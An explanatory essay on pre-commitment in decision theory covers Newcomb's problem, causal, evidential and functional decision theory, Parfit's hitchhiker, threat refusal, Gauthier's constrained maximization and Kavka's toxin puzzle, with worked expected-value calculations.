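# Keeping a Pre-commitment Toward an Agent You Cannot Fully Simulate

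## What is a pre-commitment, and what does Newcomb's problem have to do with it?

A pre-commitment is a course of action that an agent fixes in advance of the situation it is for. A general burns the bridges behind his army so that his troops cannot retreat. A government makes it a crime for its own officials to pay a ransom for hostages. Each gives up an option that it may later want badly, because of what somebody else will then expect: an enemy who foresees a fight to the end may decline to attack, and a kidnapper who foresees no ransom may look for victims elsewhere. The enemy and the kidnapper are counterparts, meaning other agents whose behaviour depends on what they expect of you. (People also bind themselves against their own later weakness, like the smoker who tells all her friends that she has quit. That needs no counterpart and raises different questions.)

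The difficulty with these commitments is timing. A commitment works through the expectation it creates, and by the time the agent has to act on it, that expectation has already worked or failed. If kidnappers seize a hostage despite the law, refusing the ransom cannot undo the kidnapping and may lead to the hostage's death. Decision theorists have mostly studied this difficulty through Newcomb's problem, an artificial case that keeps the timing and leaves out nearly everything else. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

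### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands in front of a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. Nothing she does now can change what is inside. She knows all of this except his forecast.

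| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did. This is the argument from dominance. But the predictor is reliable, so most people who take one box leave with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Philosophers remain divided; in a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take one.

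How reliable does the predictor have to be before the second argument gets a grip? Write M for the million, T for the thousand, and r for the predictor's reading accuracy, which is the probability that he correctly predicts which policy the agent has. (A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it could meet. Here only two matter: take one box, or take both.) Suppose the agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability r, so she expects r × M. If she takes both, she has T for certain and gets the million only if the predictor made a mistake, so she expects T + (1 − r) × M. One box comes out ahead when

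r × M > T + (1 − r) × M, which simplifies to r > (M + T) / 2M.

With Newcomb's sums, the break-even accuracy is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005, just above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. At 60% accuracy, which a moderately observant friend might manage, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reached the same figure in a slightly more general way. He allowed the predictor to be better at spotting one type of agent than the other, and showed that the threshold applies to the average of the two accuracies, as the agent estimates them. He concluded that the puzzle does not need the near-infallible predictor of the usual story. But the threshold is low only because the stakes are so lopsided. If the transparent box held $500,000, the required accuracy would be 0.75, and at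 $900,000 it would be 0.95. Below the threshold there is no puzzle, because both arguments favour taking both boxes.

### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the rational act is the one with the best expected causal consequences. A follower of CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as already settled, though unknown to her. Let p be her probability that the million is inside. Taking one box is then worth p × M, and taking both is worth p × M + T. Because her choice has no influence on p, she takes both, however good the predictor's record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, where a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than just a sign of one. Lewis, a two-boxer, held that the thousand is worth taking at any level of accuracy,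 since taking it doesn't affect whether the agent gets the million. Two-boxers usually answer the complaint that they end up poor by saying that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the rational act is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers use the calculation that gave 0.5005, so they take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is higher than that. The standard objection is that they seek good news even when doing so doesn't improve the outcome. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000, so that the sums match Newcomb's. A standard EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be bad news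 about the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to protect her. Agents who follow some refined versions of EDT do smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Policy-based decision theories, such as updateless decision theory and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, tell an agent to choose the best policy or decision procedure and then act on it. In functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best results, given that the predictor has a model of that same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other to display 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, but it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore takes one box, because she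 supposes that the forecast varies with her decision. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her. The theory has a conceptual difficulty, because to weigh her options the agent must imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an output that it does not in fact give. Such an output is logically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities.

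EDT and the policy-based theories recommend the same choice in Newcomb's original problem, but they recommend different choices once the agent has already seen what the counterpart did. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce payment, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once safely in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. Neither does an EDT agent, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. The driver can predict this, so he leaves both of them behind. An agent who follows functional decision theory would pay, so she gets the lift.

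Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, which is the version closer to threats. A victim sees the threat before she answers it, so refusing comes too late to give her good news about the counterpart's plans. An agent might therefore take one box on evidential grounds and still give in to a blackmailer.

### Devices, programs and resolves

An agent can fix its future conduct in quite different ways, and the decision theories do not treat them alike.

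An outside device changes the situation the agent will later face. It either removes an option, as burning the bridges does, or attaches a penalty to it, as a contract or a deposit with a third party does. Such devices raise few philosophical problems, because even a strict follower of CDT will honour a contract if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. However, they require foresight and often money.

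One way to make a pre-commitment is to fix the program that will make the decision. A seller does this when she instructs her bidding software to reject every offer under $50 and then goes on holiday. An artificial agent does it when it rewrites its own decision procedure. The nearest human equivalent is probably a trained disposition, although a person, unlike the software, can still act against it.

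A bare resolve is a decision about what to do later that leaves every option open and every payoff unchanged. Only the decision itself keeps the agent from doing something else. The hitchhiker who intends to pay has only this kind of commitment. It helps a CDT agent very little, because both she and the driver can foresee that she will recalculate in the city and keep her money. A follower of Yudkowsky and Soares needs nothing more, since she acts as she would have bound herself to act, even without the binding. Whether she is right to do so once the moment has come is a separate, long-running dispute.

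### Binding before the prediction and after it

CDT can recommend pre-commitment. Suppose that, before the predictor examines a CDT agent, somebody offers her a device that will force her to take one box. Without the device she will take both boxes, and at a reading accuracy r of 99% she expects T + (1 − r) × M, or $11,000. With it she expects r × M, or $990,000. The device would cause the predictor to expect one box, so CDT counts the gain as an effect of accepting it. She should be willing to pay anything up to the difference, which is (2r − 1) × M − T, or $979,000. The difference is zero at r = (M + T) / 2M, so a CDT agent will buy the device at exactly those accuracies at which an EDT agent would take one box without it.

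If she gets the same offer a minute after the predictor has left, the probability p that the box is full no longer depends on anything she does. She expects p × M if she is bound and p × M + T if she is not. The device would now lose her $1,000, so she would refuse it even if it were free. An agent who had accepted it earlier would now pay up to $1,000 to escape it.

With transparent boxes an EDT agent wants the device as well. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) the expected winnings of either a CDT or an EDT agent are $11,000, and a binding pre-commitment to take one box if the second box is full raises them to $990,010. (The odd $10 comes from the one case in a hundred where the box is empty and the agent is free to pick up the thousand.)

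*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) treats a policy as *ex ante* optimal if the agent would have wanted to commit to it before she faced the problem. By that standard, one-boxing is optimal and CDT's recommendation to take both boxes is not. Causal theorists can accept this without giving up their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can say that cultivating a disposition to take one box may be rational preparation for the problem, even though taking one box remains irrational once the agent faces it.

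Binding, however, is valuable only if something responds to it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering the CDT agent a second device, which would stop her from smoking in the lesion case. She would reject it no matter when it was offered, because the lesion does not respond to what she is going to do.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) supposes that a policy-maker could set the decision theory of a whole population, and asks when CDT would earn people more than EDT in Newcomb's problem. It does so whenever following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast by less than T/M, which is one in a thousand with the usual sums. If the predictor predicts both kinds of agent with accuracy r, the rise is 2r − 1, so CDT earns more only when r is below the threshold of 0.5005. But if he forecasts from age, sex and education, changing people's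 decision theory alters none of these. The rise is then zero, and two-boxers come out ahead by $1,000, even if his forecasts had been excellent up to then. Similarly, if the predictor's method cannot register a commitment device, an agent who uses one gives up the $1,000 and gains nothing. A high rate of correct forecasts is therefore weaker grounds for binding oneself than it looks, and how the counterpart makes its predictions matters a good deal.

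### Who can predict whom

Discussions of Newcomb-like problems often fail to distinguish the counterpart's ability to predict you from your ability to predict the counterpart. Of the two, only the first appears in the formulas above, as the reading accuracy r. The agent in Newcomb's problem knows the predictor's past record and his rule for filling the boxes, but she may have no idea how he makes his predictions.

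Either ability can rest on a more or less complete model of the agent. The most thorough basis is full simulation, which means running a complete copy of an agent's decision process to see what it will do. Lewis called simulation the predictive process *par excellence*, and allowed that the copy could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits or beads on an abacus. A partial model uses less, such as statistics, past behaviour, part of the source code or a proof about it. Lewis thought that even a poor replica could have significant predictive power, and that the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament. This led him to argue that when two prisoners are each deciding whether to betray the other, each faces a Newcomb problem.

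The two abilities can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | You can predict the counterpart | You cannot predict the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **The counterpart can predict you** | Two sisters who have shared a flat for years argue over whose turn it is to cook. | A borrower with a long credit history applies to a bank whose lending rules she does not know. |
| **The counterpart cannot predict you** | A stranger brings a coat back to a shop that posts its refund policy on the wall. | Two drivers who have never met reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. |

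Real cases seldom fit neatly into one cell. The bank has a credit score and some payment records, which are far less than a copy of the borrower, and she may have heard which of her friends it turned down. Nearly everyone who makes or responds to a commitment works from a partial model like this. The question is whether an agent should still make a commitment, and still keep it, when either the agent or its counterpart has only a partial model of the other.

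## Must you be able to predict the other party for a commitment to pay?

You usually don't need to be able to predict the other party for a commitment to benefit you. A commitment helps by changing what the other party does, and they act on their own reading of you. To judge whether a policy is worth having, you need an estimate of how accurate that reading is and some idea of what they do with it, but you don't need to reconstruct their thoughts. Commitments to treat others as they would treat you are an exception, because carrying them out requires some ability to read other people.

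### The hitchhiker's fare

The original version of the hitchhiker case is milder than the one with the dying traveller. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines breaking down in a desert at midnight and offering the only other driver a great reward for rescuing him. A blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie, and he never does what would be worse for himself, so the driver doesn't believe his promise and Parfit spends the night there. Parfit thinks he cannot simply decide to keep the promise, because he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. The driver is responding to the sort of person who makes the promise, so more earnest wording would not help. In Yudkowsky's life-or-death version, which appears in *Parfit’s Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions.

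The traveller has no such gift. He knows that the driver wants money and is good at reading faces, and very little else about him. Suppose that the driver reads a traveller's policy correctly with probability r, and picks up only those he expects to pay. Let V be the value of the traveller's life and c the fare. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets the lift with probability r, and so expects r × (V − c). One whose policy is to keep his money gets the lift only if the driver misreads him, and expects (1 − r) × V. Paying is the better policy when

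r × (V − c) > (1 − r) × V, which simplifies to r > V / (2V − c).

If the traveller's life is worth $1,000,000 to him (V) and the fare is $1,000 (c), the break-even accuracy is 0.50025, close to the figure for Newcomb's problem. At 60% accuracy, the payer expects $599,400 and the non-payer $400,000. The break-even accuracy rises with the fare, to 0.667 if the fare is half of V and 0.909 if it is nine-tenths.

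The traveller can use the formula without knowing how the driver thinks. He can estimate r from the driver's past successes and mistakes or, if he doesn't know those, from what he knows about how well strangers spot liars. The estimate can be vague, because both expected values are linear in r and so depend only on its average. If he thinks r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, he can use 0.7.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how differently the driver treats payers and non-payers, which determines whether paying is the better policy. Suppose he picks up payers with probability a and non-payers with probability b. If V is the value of the traveller's life and c is the fare, paying is better when a × (V − c) is greater than b × V, or when a/b exceeds V / (V − c). When the fare is small relative to V, a small difference is enough. With a $1,000 fare and a life worth $1,000,000, payers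 need to be only about 0.1% more likely than non-payers to get a lift. But if the driver picks up everybody, a/b is exactly 1, and paying leaves the traveller $1,000 worse off.

### Refusing threats

A policy of refusing threats benefits the victim only if the threatener can predict her much more accurately. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the victim would lose D = 10 by meeting the threatener's demand and H = 100 if the threat were carried out. The threatener approaches only people it expects to yield, and it identifies yielders and refusers correctly with the same probability, r. If a victim refuses, it carries out the threat with probability e.

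A yielder faces a threat with probability r and gives in, so she expects to lose r × D. A refuser faces one only if the threatener misreads her, and then suffers the harm with probability e, so she expects to lose (1 − r) × e × H. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − r) × e × H < r × D, which simplifies to r > eH / (eH + D).

| Chance that the threatener carries out a refused threat (e) | Accuracy above which refusing is better | Refuser's expected loss at r = 0.8 | Yielder's expected loss at r = 0.8 |
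|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

At e = 0.1, a victim who refuses expects to lose 10, the same amount she would lose by giving in. If e is lower, she has no reason to pay even after she is threatened, so she doesn't need a commitment. Commitment matters when e is between 0.1 and 1, because she would then rather pay than refuse once threatened, but would do better still if the threatener had never approached her.

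Lopsided stakes make a commitment to refuse threats harder to justify, although they made the hitchhiker's commitment easier to justify. The hitchhiker's life is at risk whichever policy he has. In the threat game, only the refuser risks the large loss, and she risks it whenever the threatener wrongly predicts that she will yield. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, and the threatener always followed through, refusing would be the better policy only if the threatener predicted her policy with an accuracy above 0.990.

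Refusing is the better policy if yielders attract threats more than eH/D times as often as refusers do, which is ten times as often when the threatener always follows through (e = 1). Appearing firm enough to make threats 20% less likely is far too little against such a threatener, though an effect of that size would be more than enough in the hitchhiker's position. A commitment to "never give in to threats" therefore has to influence the other party much more than a commitment to "always pay the driver" before it is worth making, even though discussions of Newcomb-like problems often recommend both for the same reason.

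The victim has to estimate e as well as r. Although e is a fact about the counterpart, she can estimate it without simulating anybody, for instance from what happened to earlier victims who refused. But e may change. Carrying out a threat after a refusal usually leaves the threatener worse off and no longer gets it the money, so the threatener has the same timing problem as its victim and may also look for a way to bind itself.

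This calculation compares two policies before any threat has arrived. It doesn't settle whether a refuser should still refuse after a threatener has misread her and made the threat, when refusing will probably lose her 100 and giving in would lose her only 10.

### When the counterpart knows only the crowd

The threatener in that example forms a view of each victim. Often it can't. Suppose that a gang is thinking of extorting money from the 1,000 shopkeepers in a town, and knows only roughly what share of them would refuse. It gains 10 from each shopkeeper who pays. Each refusal costs it 30, because it always carries out its threats and this brings trouble with the police. (These figures are invented as well.) If s is the share of refusers, the gang's expected profit per threat is

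10 × (1 − s) − 30 × s,

which is positive only when s is below 0.25. The gang therefore threatens everyone if fewer than 250 shopkeepers would refuse, and otherwise it stays away.

Suppose 100 shopkeepers are refusers and lose 100 each, while the other 900 lose 10 each. One more refuser would raise s from 0.100 to 0.101, which would not change the gang's decision, and she would lose 90 more than if she had paid. Her policy affects the decision only if exactly 249 others are refusers. In that case she saves herself 10 and the town as a whole 32,410, because 249 people would otherwise have lost 100 each and 751, including her, would have lost 10 each.

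The benefit of refusing has become a public good. Shopkeepers who would have paid enjoy the gang's absence as much as those who would have refused, and nobody can charge them for it. A shopkeeper gains 10 by refusing if exactly 249 others refuse, loses 90 if fewer do, and breaks even if more do. So refusing is in her interest only if she thinks exactly 249 others refusing is more than nine times as likely as fewer refusing. A town where everyone refuses is stable, since no threats arrive and refusing costs nothing, but unfortunately a town where everyone pays is stable too.

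Followers of EDT or a policy-based theory may reply that shopkeepers who reason alike will choose alike, so one shopkeeper's decision is in effect a decision for many. The strength of this reply depends on how similar their reasoning is, and 1,000 shopkeepers who have never discussed the matter may not reason very similarly.

The more ordinary solutions either bind everyone at once or let the gang identify individual refusers. A law against paying, if the town can enforce it, raises the share of refusers from 0.1 to nearly 1 in one step. A shopkeeper could also put her name on a public list of people who have deposited a large sum that they forfeit if they ever pay. If the gang checks the list, it can treat her differently from her neighbours, and her policy again protects her individually. Otherwise, she exposes herself to retaliation for refusing and gets almost no protection in return.

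### Cooperators who must read as well as be read

The hitchhiker and the refuser can follow their policies without knowing anything about the person they are dealing with, but someone whose policy is to cooperate with those who will cooperate in return needs to know something about the other person. The philosopher David Gauthier made this policy central to *Morals by Agreement* (1986), his attempt to derive morality from rational self-interest.

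Gauthier's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A "straightforward maximizer" always defects. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people were transparent, constrained maximizers would recognize each other and never cooperate with a defector. Gauthier supposed instead that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions, but not with certainty.

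Set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being the victim at 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual defection u′, with u″ larger than u′. Gauthier's condition uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him, and he exploits her.
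- s is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

The expected payoffs, which *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) reproduces along with the condition, are as follows:

- Constrained maximizer: u′ + s × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − s) × q × u′
- Straightforward maximizer: u′ + s × q × (1 − u′)

Both start from u′, which is what they get when nobody trusts anybody. The constrained maximizer gains when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and she loses when a straightforward maximizer takes her in. The straightforward maximizer gains whenever he meets a cooperator and gets away with it. Constrained maximization has the higher expected payoff when

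p/q > (1 − u′) / (u″ − u′) + (1 − s) × u′ / (s × (u″ − u′)).

If mutual defection is worth 1/3 and mutual cooperation 2/3, the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/s. When constrained maximizers make up half the population, p/q has to exceed 3. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2 the ratio is 4, and the constrained maximizer expects 0.433 compared with 0.400 for her rival. If only a quarter of the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio has to exceed 5, and she expects 0.350 compared with her rival's 0.367. She judges people as well as before but meets fewer who are trustworthy. With these values of p and q, the two policies do equally well when a third of the population are constrained maximizers. If there are hardly any, no realistic skill at recognition is enough, because 1/s grows without limit as s approaches zero.

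The cooperator does have to predict the other party, but a fairly good guess is enough. Suppose, as a simplification that is not in Gauthier, that each constrained maximizer judges any counterpart correctly with probability r, and that two of them who meet judge each other independently. Then p is r² and q is 1 − r. For the commitment to benefit her, r has to be above about 0.79 when half the population cooperates, and above about 0.85 when a quarter does. That is a demanding level of accuracy for judging strangers, but far less than a simulation would provide.

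The formula leaves out some mistakes. One cooperator may recognise another and trust her, while she takes him for a cheat and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model, then argues, more seriously, that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The example treats the share of cooperators as given, but if everybody chooses a disposition by the same calculation, that share depends on what they choose. If it starts above one-third, more people would find it worthwhile to become cooperators, and if it starts below, the existing cooperators would have reason to stop. The condition is therefore sound advice for a newcomer who knows the population, but it does not establish that a society of rational agents would arrive at cooperation.

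Uzan-Milofsky (2006) reports in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993 and came to regard the prisoner's dilemma as the wrong starting point for a theory of cooperation. The inequality still holds, since it follows from the payoffs and the probabilities alone, but it cannot support a whole moral theory.

*Translucent Players* (2016) gives a simpler condition for the same dilemma. Let b be what you gain if the other player cooperates, and c what you lose by cooperating yourself. You believe that the other player will cooperate with probability β, and that if you switch to defecting, there is a probability α that your intention will leak out and the other player will defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α) × βb, so it is rational to cooperate if and only if αβb > c. With b = 10, c = 3 and β =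 0.8, α has to be above 0.375. In this model, your prediction of the other player is a single number, β. If α is zero, no value of β satisfies the inequality for a positive c, and the usual argument for defection holds.

### Character that shows

An agent can also influence how easily others can read it. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, by the economist Robert Frank (1987), starts from the observation that a blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Economists usually treat people's tastes as fixed in advance, but in Frank's model they depend on how well they help people bind themselves to a course of action that will later look unattractive.

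The desert driver illustrates why visibility matters, again with made-up numbers. He believes that half of all stranded travellers would pay his $1,000 fare, and the trip costs him $600 in time and fuel, so he wants a better than 60% chance of payment. A traveller with a perfect poker face says she'll pay. Her expression is the same whether or not she means it, so his estimate stays at 50% and he leaves her there, even if she is honest. Now suppose he knows that another traveller blushes at 90% of her lies and 10% of her honest promises. If she promises without blushing, his estimate rises to 90% and he takes her. He therefore takes 90% of honest blushers and 10% of dishonest ones.

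The blush does the traveller little good unless she also intends to keep her word. The honest traveller with the poker face has a good policy, but it can fail simply because nobody can see it. That gives her a reason to become easier to read, perhaps by letting the driver telephone someone she has dealt with before.

A conscience also changes the traveller's incentives, unlike a bare resolve. If keeping the $1,000 would make the traveller feel wretched enough, the feeling works like the penalty in a contract, and even a follower of CDT would pay. But people can't acquire a conscience at will.

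Gauthier accepted that a self-interested person can sometimes do better by having no conscience and faking the signs of one. But he thought the pretence would often fail, because other people may be too good at detecting it or because keeping it up may be too great a strain. How often it fails is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the means of detection available.

### Whether the counterpart responds at all

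The agent does have to know that the counterpart responds to her policy, unlike the lesion in the smoking case. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver acts for an understandable reason, which is that he wants to get paid, unlike the alien who runs strange experiments in other problems of this type. A traveller who knows this has good reason to think that being someone who pays will affect what the driver does, even without knowing anything else about him.

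Parfit gives a grimmer example, which he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The owner thinks the robber may well kill the whole family whether or not he gets the gold, since they could report his car to the police. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and within seconds he is begging the robber to go ahead. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

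The owner doesn't know whether the robber would shoot a child, or what he would have done with the witnesses. He relies on the simpler facts that the robber came for the gold, can see the drug take effect, and will leave once force cannot get the safe open. If any of these were false, the drug would protect nobody. A robber who communicated by written notes from the next room would carry on as planned, and so would one who had come for revenge.

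Even a small chance of facing such a counterpart can change which policy is best. Go back to the threat game with D = 10, H = 100 and e = 1, and suppose that most threateners read their victims with 99% accuracy. Against them, a refuser expects to lose 1 and a yielder 9.9. But let a share x of threateners be indiscriminate, perhaps because they use automated messages, and threaten everyone. Against those, a refuser loses 100 and a yielder 10. Refusing is the better policy overall only if

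(1 − x) × 1 + x × 100 < (1 − x) × 9.9 + x × 10,

which requires x to be below about 9%. If all of the threateners carried out only half of their refused threats, the limit would be about 19%.

A victim who wants to know whether refusing will protect her should therefore look at how the other party has treated people whose policies it knew. If it has mostly threatened people it knew would pay and left known refusers alone, its threats depend on the target's policy, and she can then ask how well it would predict hers. If it has threatened both groups equally often, a reputation for refusing won't keep it away, however accurately it could have predicted who would pay.

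## Is it rational to carry out a commitment once the moment has come?

Suppose a victim adopts a policy of refusing threats, but a threatener misreads her as a yielder and threatens her. As before, she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, and the threatener always follows through. It reads people correctly 95% of the time, which is above the 91% at which refusing becomes the better policy. It threatens five out of 100 refusers, who lose 500 in total, compared with 95 out of 100 yielders, who lose 950. This victim is one of the five, and nobody else will ever learn what she does, so she has no reputation to protect.

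Both sides can agree that refusers do better as a group and that this refuser would now lose less by paying. They disagree about which fact determines what it is rational for her to do. She can't avoid the problem by making an exception for threateners who mistake her for a yielder. This threatener threatens a refuser only by mistake, so with that exception she would pay whenever she was threatened. She would then be a yielder, and an accurate threatener would treat her as one.

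### Kavka's deterrent and his toxin

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered an agent who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would kill innocent people and do no good once the attack had happened. Nuclear deterrence was the obvious example. Kavka argued that it could be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. But a fully rational and good agent could not form the intention, because she would know she would not retaliate. She might therefore have a moral reason to corrupt herself so that she could form it.

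Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) poses a similar problem without the killing. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. The money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it even if you then decide not to drink. If the million is worth 100 to you and the illness lowers that by 10, you get 90 if you form the intention and drink, and 100 if you form it and don't drink.

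Kavka thought that a rational person couldn't collect the money just by deciding to. At midnight she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and nobody can intend to do what she knows she won't do. Her ability to predict her own behavior is therefore the obstacle. The billionaire doesn't have to predict anything, since he pays for her state of mind at midnight.

The toxin drinker and the hitchhiker who is already safe in the city have to act after their commitments have succeeded, whereas the retaliator and the misread victim have to act because theirs have failed. This difference became important to Gauthier.

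### Does the act inherit the merits of the policy?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off. He had already applied this idea to deterrence, where it implies that an agent who was right to make a threat should carry it out if it fails to deter. By the same reasoning, the misread victim should refuse, because the policy was worth having despite the risk of a misreading.

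He later narrowed the claim in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), where the test is whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes, because she ends up with 90 instead of nothing. Refusing the threat fails, because the victim loses 100 and would have lost at most 10 as a yielder, so she may pay. But a threatener who knows she follows this rule can work out that she will pay, and her policy of refusing no longer protects her. Gauthier's revised test preserves promises like the hitchhiker's but gives up most deterrents.

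Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended "resolute choice". A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she will then be willing to complete. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and follows it, as long as events stay within what she anticipated. McClennen argued on practical grounds that sophisticated choosers must pay for locks and contracts or forgo the gains of the best plan, while resolute choosers get those gains without the expense. The victim anticipated some misreadings when making the plan, so a resolute victim refuses.

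Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. The householder who drugs himself to defeat an armed robber is rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". In a later essay, "Bombs and Coconuts", he used a case very like the misread victim's against Gauthier. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The other frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the bomber, by an oversight, threatens him again over a coconut. Parfit thought that acquiring the disposition had been rational, but that dying for a coconut would be irrational.

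MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a similar approach called global CDT, which assesses people, dispositions and acts separately, each by its own effects. It can then be right to be disposed to refuse threats but wrong to refuse this one.

Lewis reached the same verdict on the act. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) he gave the two-boxers' usual answer, that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, refusers are spared threats as a reward for being disposed to act irrationally, and the reward does not make refusing rational. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that causal theorists are consistent, which was not in doubt.

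Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that the game is rigged by describing an absurd rule that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people rich for using this rule, and nobody would conclude that the rule was rational. But that predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever her reasons. The threatener is like Newcomb's predictor because it cares only whether the victim will pay, not how she reasons. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it does not show that a victim whom the threatener has misread has a reason to refuse.

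Causal theorists also try to explain why the policy appeals to people. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two boxes with identical contents. Both contain $100 if a predictor expected you to choose the left one, and $10 if he expected you to choose the right one. Many people feel that they should take the left box. Gallow thinks they are confusing control over what they will believe about the money with control over the money. He argues that a friend who could see inside both boxes would see no reason for you to prefer either, and would think you foolish to pay $90 for the left one.

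The misread victim knows as much as the friend does. She can see that the threat has arrived, and refusing will not undo it. The test therefore favours paying, although the day before, a friend who cared about her would have wanted her to be someone who refuses.

### Is the lack of a binding device an excuse?

Defenders of standard decision theory can say that the theory isn't at fault when an agent loses because she can't bind herself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) made this argument about a case called Satan's Apple, which Meacham retells. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

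Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more adds to her pleasure and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly all of the apple and remain in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that the fault lay in her inability to bind herself rather than in her decision rule.

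Meacham uses the name Binding Principle for the general claim that counterintuitive results do not count against a decision rule if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He shows that accepting the principle has some unwelcome consequences in the argument about riches. Causal theorists have long pointed out that evidential theorists sometimes end up poor too. When the boxes are transparent, evidential theorists take both, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves them only the thousand.

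In another example, from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win. An EDT agent who hears "win" prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one who hears "lose" prefers losing $1 to losing $2, so she bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to finish $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 up.

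If the Binding Principle is correct, neither example counts against EDT, because an EDT agent who could bind herself would do so before seeing the boxes or hearing the predictor, and would do well in both cases. This defense does not work for CDT. If a predictor made his forecast before a CDT agent was born, no commitment she makes can cause him to have predicted one box, so she still takes both. The principle was meant to protect standard decision theory, but it therefore leaves causal theorists without their best replies.

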